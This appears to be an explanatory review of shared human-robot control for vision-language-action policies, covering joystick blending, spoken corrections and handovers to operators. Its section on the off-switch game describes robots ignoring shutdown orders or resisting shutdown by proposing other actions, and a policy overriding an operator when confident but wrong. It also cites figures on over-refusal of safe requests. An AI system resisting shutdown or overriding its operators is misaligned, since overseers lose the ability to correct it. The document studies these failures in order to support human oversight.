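An expert also tried ten LIBERO-PRO tasks with swapped objects or changed goals, the kind of test in which π0.5 tends to reach for a memorized location. The VLA alone succeeded 15.0% of the time on average. With any of the three rules, success rose above 92%, and the expert steered for only 11% to 30% of the time. A person who knows the goal and is watching the robot can therefore compensate for a policy that misreads the instruction.

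### Treating the joystick command as a measurement

Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Assistron*, also combine a joystick with an unmodified π0.5, but the operator's command influences the movement while the VLA is still generating it. They treat the VLA's distribution of possible actions as a prior and the joystick command u as a noisy measurement of the action a that the operator intends. Bayes' rule gives

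p(a | u) ∝ p(u | a) · p(a)

In one dimension, suppose the policy proposes a movement of 4 with a variance of 1, and the operator commands 0. If both distributions are bell curves, the most probable action is an average weighted by the inverse of each variance. With a command variance of 0.25, the result is

(4/1 + 0/0.25) / (1/1 + 1/0.25) = 4/5 = 0.8

With a command variance of 4, the result is 4/1.25 = 3.2. As the command variance increases, the robot goes from following the joystick almost exactly to mostly keeping to the policy's movement.

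These results match linear blending with α at 0.2 and 0.8. Trautman proved that linear blending is the special case in which a single bell curve describes the policy's options. The methods differ when the options form several curves. At the vase, the policy might assign equal probability to routes 4 units to the left and 4 units to the right, each with a variance of 1. The operator commands 3 units to the left, also with a variance of 1. The command is about 160,000 times as probable under the left route as under the right one, so nearly all the probability moves to the left, centred on 3.5 units, and the gripper clears the vase. Linear blending combines the command with whichever route the policy sampled, and half the time that is the one on the right.

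Assistron works through the following steps.

1. The operator says what they want. Speech-recognition software turns this into text, and the VLA starts the task by itself.
2. A small network examines the wrist camera's image and estimates the probability that the gripper is about to grasp or release something. If this is high and the VLA is also about to open or close the gripper, the system suspends the gripper command and alerts the operator on a screen and through the joystick. The operator can also step in at any other time by moving the joystick.
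3. The software converts the joystick command into joint movements and repeats it to fill an action chunk.
4. The VLA refines random noise into its own action chunk. At each step of that process, the software adds a push towards the operator's command.
5. When the operator has finished the grasp or release, the VLA continues alone.

The push in step 4 is approximately

(1 − t)/t · (u − â) / (r² + σ²)

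where t runs from 0 to 1 as the noise becomes an action, â is the current estimate of the finished action, σ² is the command's variance, and r² = (1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²) allows for the error in that estimate. Halfway through, with â at 4 and u at 0, the push is −5.3 if σ² is 0.25 and −0.9 if it is 4. Because the remaining steps still run through the VLA, it can adjust the rest of the arm to suit the correction.

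### How well Assistron worked

Seventeen able-bodied novices rearranged objects on a table to match a picture. They had seven minutes to open a drawer, put a grape in it, put an avocado in a box, and stand a pen and a tube of toothpaste in two cups. Each participant did the task with Assistron, with a joystick alone, and with the VLA using spoken commands alone.

| Control | Parts of the task completed | Average time |
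|---|---|---|
| Joystick alone | 96.3% | 305.9 s |
| Assistron | 91.3% | 324.5 s |
| VLA with spoken commands | 13.7% | always ran out of time |

Assistron was slightly slower and less successful than the joystick alone, so its benefit is reduced effort. Participants steered for 41.7% of the time and spoke for 14.8%, for a total of about 183 seconds of active input. They reported significantly less mental and physical effort than with the joystick, but rated Assistron lower on trust and on whether the robot did what they wanted.

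People who were slow with the joystick saved the most time with Assistron. Part of that pattern could be due to chance, since anyone who happened to have a bad joystick run would appear to improve afterwards.

Song and colleagues also compared ways of combining the commands on one task, putting the grape in the drawer. Their method was significantly faster than direct steering, but they report no significant difference in time between it and linear blending. The gripper took a significantly shorter path with their method than with direct steering or linear blending.

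Assistron's trigger near contact is based on physical difficulty, not uncertainty about the goal. If the operator says "empty the jug" and there are several jugs, Assistron will move to whichever one the VLA selects and alert the operator only when the gripper is about to close. The alert still comes before any harm is done, but the operator has to notice that it is the wrong jug.

### Corrections during a movement

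Operators can also correct a movement by speaking. LILAC, an early system for this, grew out of LILA, in which the spoken instruction changes what the joystick does. Both are useful when the joystick has only two axes but the arm can move in six directions. After "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the stick one way brings the gripper to the book, and pushing it another way carries the book to the shelf. The model computes a matrix B from the instruction and the scene, and the arm's movement is B multiplied by the joystick's position.

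LILA keeps the same instruction for the whole task, so an operator whose book is slightly tilted at the shelf may have no way to straighten it. *No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023) lets the operator say "tilt down a little bit" partway through the task. The joystick then controls the tilt until the operator presses a button to return to the earlier instruction. GPT-3, a language model, classifies each phrase by whether it depends on the objects in the scene. "To the left" doesn't, so the system can learn it from a few examples and use it anywhere.

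Twelve people used LILAC for desk tasks such as watering a plant and opening a drawer. They grasped objects, moved them and completed tasks significantly more often with LILAC than with LILA or a fully autonomous policy. All three systems learned from the same small set of demonstrations, which was probably far too small for the autonomous policy. LILAC interprets each phrase separately, so it cannot handle "no, the other way" or "undo that". "Rotate" and "tilt" were also ambiguous, because some participants meant them from their own viewpoint and others from the robot's.

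*Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) uses brief key presses to steer π0-FAST, a vision-language-action (VLA) model. The model generates each action chunk as a series of tokens, starting with the broad shape of the movement and ending with the fine detail. A key press for "left" replaces the first few tokens, and the model generates the rest to fit.

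One test used a deliberately ambiguous instruction, to pick up "the block" when four blocks surrounded a bowl. Replacing one token sent the arm to the intended block in 38% of trials, and replacing two did so in every trial. Replacing six made the path less direct and sometimes caused the arm to overshoot. Key presses also corrected the VLA's errors when it misread clear instructions. For two of four descriptions, such as "the green cube", steering raised the rate at which it took the right block from 0% to 100%.

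In a study by Chan and Kao, seven people used key presses to steer a robot controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Steering raised the robot's success rate at putting a banana in a drawer and closing the drawer from 10.0% to 72.5%. Chan and Kao did not test the key presses without the VLA, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the model and how much from the operators.

### Why a new instruction may have no effect

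In one of Assistron's trials, the robot had just opened a drawer when the operator told it to put the grape inside. The VLA stayed at the drawer until the operator steered the arm away. *Causeway* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem by changing the instruction during or just after a task, using 71 pairs of tasks from the LIBERO-Goal kitchen in which the second task involved a different object.

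| Policy | Success after a new instruction | Success with Causeway |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 26.0% | 61.6% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 9.9% | 47.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.4% | 64.5% |

All three policies nearly always succeed at these tasks when they start from the usual position. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, OpenVLA-OFT followed nearly all swapped instructions in this kitchen when it received them at the start.

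The difference comes from where the arm is. Demonstrations of a task begin from a standard position, so few of them start with the gripper around another object. Wang and colleagues gave the policies the same image with the old and the new instruction and measured how much the movement changed. As the gripper approached the first object, the change shrank to between a tenth and a hundredth of its original size, even though the new instruction still changed the model's representation of the text.

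An operator is most likely to say "not that one" when the gripper is clearly heading for the wrong object, but the policy responds least to commands at that point. Similarly, if the robot asks a question late in a movement, it may be unable to act on the answer.

Causeway moves the arm back to a position from which the policy can start the new task. It takes a suitable pose from that task's demonstrations and calculates a change to the numbers inside the VLA that would move the arm towards that pose. It adds that change at each step until the arm is close, and then the policy continues alone. Exaggerating the effect of the new instruction, as CAG does, raised average success by at most 3.6 percentage points. With OpenVLA-OFT, an ordinary controller that followed a hand-designed path to the pose did better than Causeway, at 73.7%, so getting the arm to a familiar position matters most.

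On a real arm with seven pairs of tasks, Causeway raised the success rate from 14.3% to 94.3% when a new instruction came just before the grasp. Causeway requires the objects' locations, and it can only restore a task that the policy has already learned.

### When the policy is confidently wrong

Weighting the policy by its certainty can override the operator when the policy is certain but wrong. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the policy's variance is 0.01 instead of 1. An operator who commands 0 with a variance of 0.25 then gets a movement of 3.85, almost exactly what the policy proposed. A policy that always emptied the coffee jug in training can have a variance this small even if the operator has asked for the stock. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the operator's corrections are among the movements the VLA might produce. They suggest detecting when this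 assumption fails and falling back to plain teleoperation.

The agreement rule in SAPS has a similar weakness when the right and wrong targets are close together. If the jugs are 30° apart and the policy is heading straight for the coffee, an operator who steers straight for the stock gets only 0.6% of the control. To get much more, they would have to push sharply away from the coffee. Zhou and colleagues describe operators backing the arm out in this way and say that partial disagreement may need better rules. Takeover avoids the problem while the operator is steering, but once they let go, the policy can turn back to the coffee.

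Hindsight optimization failed in the same way on a smaller scale. When the camera misjudged the position of a bite of food, the robot kept moving the fork back to the wrong spot while the participant tried to adjust it. Javdani and colleagues suggest reducing the assistance when this seems to be happening.

Corrections can also be used to retrain the policy. *BlenDAgger* (2026) describes a system that blends a demonstrator's corrections with the policy's movements and fine-tunes the policy on the result. But the blend still contains part of the policy's mistake. For example, if the policy moves 4 units, the demonstrator commands 0 and α is 0.5, the new training example is a movement of 2 units.

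Some operators would rather keep control even when assistance improves their results. Zhou and colleagues tested SAPS with a man with quadriplegia who had long experience controlling robots and used his shoulders to move large joysticks. On the real arm, blending cut his task times by 15.5% without lowering his success rate. He still ranked plain teleoperation first, and he rated its workload at 27.5, compared with 36.7 to 44.2 for the three blending rules. He had no training with the blended controls and did not know which rule was active, so he could not predict how the arm would respond.

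## Handing the decision or the controls back to the operator

Blending keeps the policy involved in most movements, but sometimes the robot should leave the choice to the operator. It can hold still, propose an action and wait for approval, or hand over the controls.

If only the operator's intent is unclear, the robot can usually just propose an action and ask for confirmation. A kitchen robot that can lift and pour either of two jugs only needs to know which one to empty, and the operator can answer "Shall I empty the coffee?" with one word. Casper's confirmation step works this way. Handing over the joystick would also resolve the ambiguity, but the operator would then have to do the pouring.

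Confirming an instruction does not help a robot that lacks the skill to carry it out. A policy that cannot grip a jar's lid will fail even if the operator confirms that they want the jar opened. Someone who can do the task then needs to take the controls, as in UPS when "none of the above" is the only option left.

If the action might cause harm, the robot should usually hold still first, then explain the problem or offer a safer alternative. But caution can also lead to unjustified refusals. In the simulations in *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot that always complied had an unsafe rate of 70.2%. Refusing whenever the estimated risk was high cut this to 25.8%, with an average of 10.6 refusals per episode. A trained policy reached 0.5% with 19.2 refusals per episode, but a smaller share of its refusals were justified (78%, compared with 91% for the risk-based policy).

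### When stopping is unsafe

Holding still works well when the gripper is empty. If the robot is carrying a full pan of hot soup, a sudden stop can itself cause an accident. An arm moving at half a metre per second that stops in a tenth of a second decelerates at 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, which could throw soup over the rim. Stopping over a full second reduces the deceleration to a tenth of that.

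The robot also has to keep its load safe after it stops. If the stop cuts power to the motors, the arm may sag or the gripper may open. If the robot freezes in place, a jug it was pouring keeps emptying, and a pan of soup it was holding over a lit burner keeps heating. It would be better to level the pan, set it down on the nearest clear surface and then wait. The designer has to work out such a response for each kind of load in advance, because a robot that is unsure what to do is unlikely to come up with a good one.

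### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed when a robot gains by letting a person overrule it. The robot is considering one action, whose value to the person is U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's only aim is to get the most value for the person, but it is unsure what U is. Its gain from waiting is

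E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's belief and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U.

Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. A faultless operator allows the action only when it is good, so waiting for the operator's decision has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is 6 more than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for such an operator, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

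If the operator gives the wrong answer at rate e in both cases, waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 30 = 8 − 14e

which falls below 2 when e exceeds about 0.43. At 0.5 the operator's answer carries no information, and waiting is worth only 1. The cost of a question comes off as well. If it is 1, the limit on the operator's error rate drops to 0.36.

The more confident a robot is, the fewer operator mistakes it should tolerate before acting on its own. If the probability of the good outcome is 0.98, acting is worth 9.2 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.4e, where e is the operator's error rate, so the robot should act if the operator errs more than about 6% of the time. A robot with no doubt has reason to wait only for a person who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring is sometimes wrong, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool,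 which should not offer the child an off switch.

### Objections to the argument

The robot's belief has to be accurate. Suppose the true probability of the good outcome is 0.8, but the robot believes it is 0.98 and knows that the operator errs 10% of the time. It calculates an expected value of 9.2 for acting and 8.8 for waiting, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6.6.

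In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects to the whole approach, arguing that safety should depend on something like one small, verified module because getting every part of the robot's beliefs right is unrealistic. In one example, a programming error gives the robot the wrong measure of value 10% of the time. In half of those cases, the robot ignores an order to shut down and causes a loss of 50, which outweighs all the good it does otherwise. Adding a built-in stop that takes effect whatever the robot calculates makes the expected value positive again, at 0.9. This protection disappears if the robot can avoid the situations in which the stop works. Carey's argument supports the earlier advice that a robot should obey an order to stop without first inferring what the operator meant.

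Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the robot may also misunderstand the answer. Neth adapts an example in which an assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking Alice first is worth 40.5. Asking therefore does worse than booking if Rob mishears "yes" as "no", or the reverse, more than about 1.2% of the time. Neth also notes that the proof assumes an agent that maximises average value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it.

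In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, an assistant has code that deletes files, and only the assistant can see whether the code is for the old or the new version of an operating system. Only the user knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations of code and computer version are equally likely.

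| User's system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by refusing on the old system and agreeing on the new one, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. A perfectly rational user is therefore better off if the assistant sometimes doesn't ask.

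Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. An operator in another room can't see the jugs, so the kitchen robot should send a picture with its proposal. Sharing only some of the information is less dependable, because telling the person somewhat more can make it optimal for the assistant to defer less often.

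*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* extends the game to many rounds. A robot with more actions to suggest loses future opportunities by switching off, so it may pause and propose something else when told to shut down. Giving the person a separate "wait" reply removes this conflict. For the kitchen robot, "not that jug" and "stop" should be different buttons, because "no" could mean either. The essay also describes a household robot that would be safe but nearly useless because it asks permission before touching each mug, plate and cushion.

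### How a policy can detect that it lacks the skill

Deciding when a robot should hand over to the operator requires a measure of how well its policy's training covers the current situation. One common method is to train two or more policies and check whether they disagree. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) describes how to get a similar measure from a single policy without changing it.

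As a VLA processes its images and instruction, it turns them into long lists of numbers. Keller and colleagues store these lists for the training demonstrations and check how close a new situation comes to them. The similarity of two lists z and z′ is

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how far apart they can be and still count as similar. The uncertainty is

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) · (K + λI)⁻¹ · k(Z, z)

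where Z is the set of stored lists, K holds the similarities between them, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. With one stored demonstration and λ at 0.001, the uncertainty is 0.001 for an exact match, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and almost 1 at 3ℓ. The calculation uses no information about whether the policy succeeded.

The researchers tested this on SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, in ten simulated LIBERO tasks. They ranked starting situations by uncertainty and passed the most uncertain to a stronger policy, which stood in for a human helper. A score of 0 means the ranking was no better than random, and 1 means it was as good as a ranking made with hindsight.

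| What ranks the situations | All tasks together | Within a task, standard scenes | Within a task, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty from the movement generator | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Uncertainty from the images and text | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Disagreement between two policies | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0.52 | n/a | n/a |

Across tasks, counting demonstrations worked as well as any of the uncertainty measures, so the measures were mostly detecting which tasks the policy had little training on. The measures are useful when nobody has kept a count, as with a new chore in a home. Within a task, they were weak until the researchers altered the inputs, for example by rewording the instruction or blacking out the wrist camera. The helper in that test had trained on the same kinds of alterations, which made handing over more worthwhile than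 it might otherwise be. Even so, the helper did 9 percentage points worse than the original policy when something hid most of the target object.

The measure based on the movement generator perfectly distinguished normal instructions from ones with a false premise, which came from another task and named objects absent from the scene. Jang and colleagues' retrained policies could not detect absent objects. But the movement-generator measure also distinguished normal instructions perfectly from strongly reworded ones, and almost perfectly from ones with a single typo. A robot that handed over control whenever the measure rose would probably stop for harmless spelling mistakes.

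The uncertainty measure would also miss ambiguity that is common in the training recordings. If they often paired "empty the jug" with a view of two jugs, the measured uncertainty would be low even though the instruction doesn't specify which jug. The measure is therefore better suited to deciding whether to hand over the controls than whether to ask what the operator means. Keller and colleagues tested only handovers before a task began, with no people involved.

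Work announced in November by Technische Universität München has a similar scope. In *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026), Ralf Römer describes a VLA-controlled robot that stops and waits for help when it is unsure what to do. The researchers then retrain it on those situations, storing each new skill in a separate add-on so that the robot keeps its old ones. They report up to 20% less training. Römer appears to be the lead developer of SAVE, the training method that Keller and colleagues built on. The robot stops when it is unsure whether it can do the task, so the work addresses missing skill rather than unclear intent. The announcement gives no figures on how often the robot stops needlessly or fails to stop.

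### Taking over the controls

A person needs time to take over. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), an operator used a force-feedback controller to recover from failures of a bolt-driving tool. Across 20 trials, the operator needed 3 to 10 seconds after the robot was stopped to gain effective manual control. A gripper moving at 10 centimetres per second would travel between 30 centimetres and a metre in that time, so a robot that hands over in the middle of a movement first has to reach a state it can hold safely. The measurement starts when the robot stops, so it excludes the time an operator in another room would need to notice.

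After a handover, the operator has to understand the situation. The bolting study suggests that avoiding self-collisions during manual recovery may depend on the operator's awareness of the robot's posture as well as their skill. The interface therefore shows the whole robot, but the operator has to watch that display and the bolt at once. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), a study of long-distance teleoperation, two participants had trouble judging depth on video, which weakened their sense of control.

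Handing control to a remote operator also depends on the connection. In the simulations in *TEAR* (2026), delays mainly made remote operators slower, while severe data loss also made them fail more often. *TEAR* keeps a VLA on the robot for when the connection is poor, and *Prompt2Auto* (2025) lets the robot finish its current skill alone if the operator drops out. Finishing makes sense when the goal is settled. But if the operator took over because the policy was about to pour away the stock, a dropped connection would return control to the policy that made the mistake. The robot should record why the operator stepped in, and if the reason was a wrong goal, it should hold still when the connection drops.

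The way an operator regains control after an interruption needs its own design. *TeleHairing* (2026), on remote haircutting, recommends handling interruptions as part of the control loop, not only as a loss of signal. Suppose the robot copies the position of the operator's hand, and the hand moves 20 centimetres while the robot has lost track of it. If the robot resumed copying at once, it would lunge 20 centimetres, which is dangerous when it is holding scissors.

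### Approving wrong proposals

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of an imperfect person, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. Routine approval doesn't follow this pattern. Suppose an operator approves every good proposal and 90% of the bad ones. In the earlier example, deferring is then worth 8 − 0.9 × 6 = 2.6, barely more than the 2 from acting at once. The operator is wrong in only 18% of all cases, well below the 43% limit, but every mistake lets a bad action through.

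People tend to trust robots more than the robots' performance justifies. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants were more likely to follow the robot, and most often explained the conflict by assuming the person had forgotten or overlooked something. This happened whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency. An operator who correctly remembers that the left jug holds the stock might therefore defer to a robot that says otherwise.

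A robot's pleasant manner can increase people's trust in it even when its work is no better. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) reports that 68% of the participants who worked with an attentive but poorly performing robot expressed high trust in its abilities. In a pilot study described in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), people trusted a robot more when it offered encouragement and help unprompted, but they solved the puzzles no more accurately. Neither study asked people to approve a robot's actions one after another, so they are only indirect evidence about confirmation prompts. They suggest that a polite "Shall I go ahead?" is a weak safeguard. A question that names the action, such as "Shall I pour the stock down the sink?", gives the operator something to check.

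### Remote workers for home robots

Some makers of home robots have their own staff take over difficult jobs. 1X plans to deliver its humanoid NEO to US homes from late 2026. Mielnik (2026) reports in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that people will steer it at first because it cannot yet work fully autonomously. 1X says on its own page that owners can schedule a 1X Expert to guide NEO through any chore it doesn't know, which also helps it learn. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that these experts wear virtual-reality headsets and that owners can keep the robot out of parts of the home. NEO does not pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things.

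Scheduled sessions are less useful for doubts that arise partway through a task than for chores everyone knows the robot can't do. Weave's laundry-folding robot, Isaac 0, gets help on demand. eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* reports that, according to the company, a specialist takes over remotely for 5 to 10 seconds when the robot meets a difficult garment or makes a mistake it can't fix, then hands control back. The specialist can see through cameras on the robot's head and wrists. Laundry suits this approach because a half-folded shirt can be left until the specialist takes over.

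With these services, the householder shares the operator's role with a remote worker, who has the skill to do the task but may not know what the householder wants. If NEO cannot tell which jug to empty, a worker who sees the same two jugs through its cameras won't know either, and may empty the wrong one. A robot that is unsure what the householder wants should therefore ask them before it connects to anyone else.

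### EU law on stopping and oversight

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an emergency stop to halt a dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. A robot that freezes while holding a full pan could fail to meet this requirement. If a machine needs to stop without cutting power to its motors, its control system must monitor and maintain the stopped state.

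Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems classed as high-risk, which do not automatically include every home robot. Overseers must be able to override the system's output and stop it in a safe state. The provider must also design the system so that overseers can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. The Act's original timetable applied these duties to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date by up to a year.
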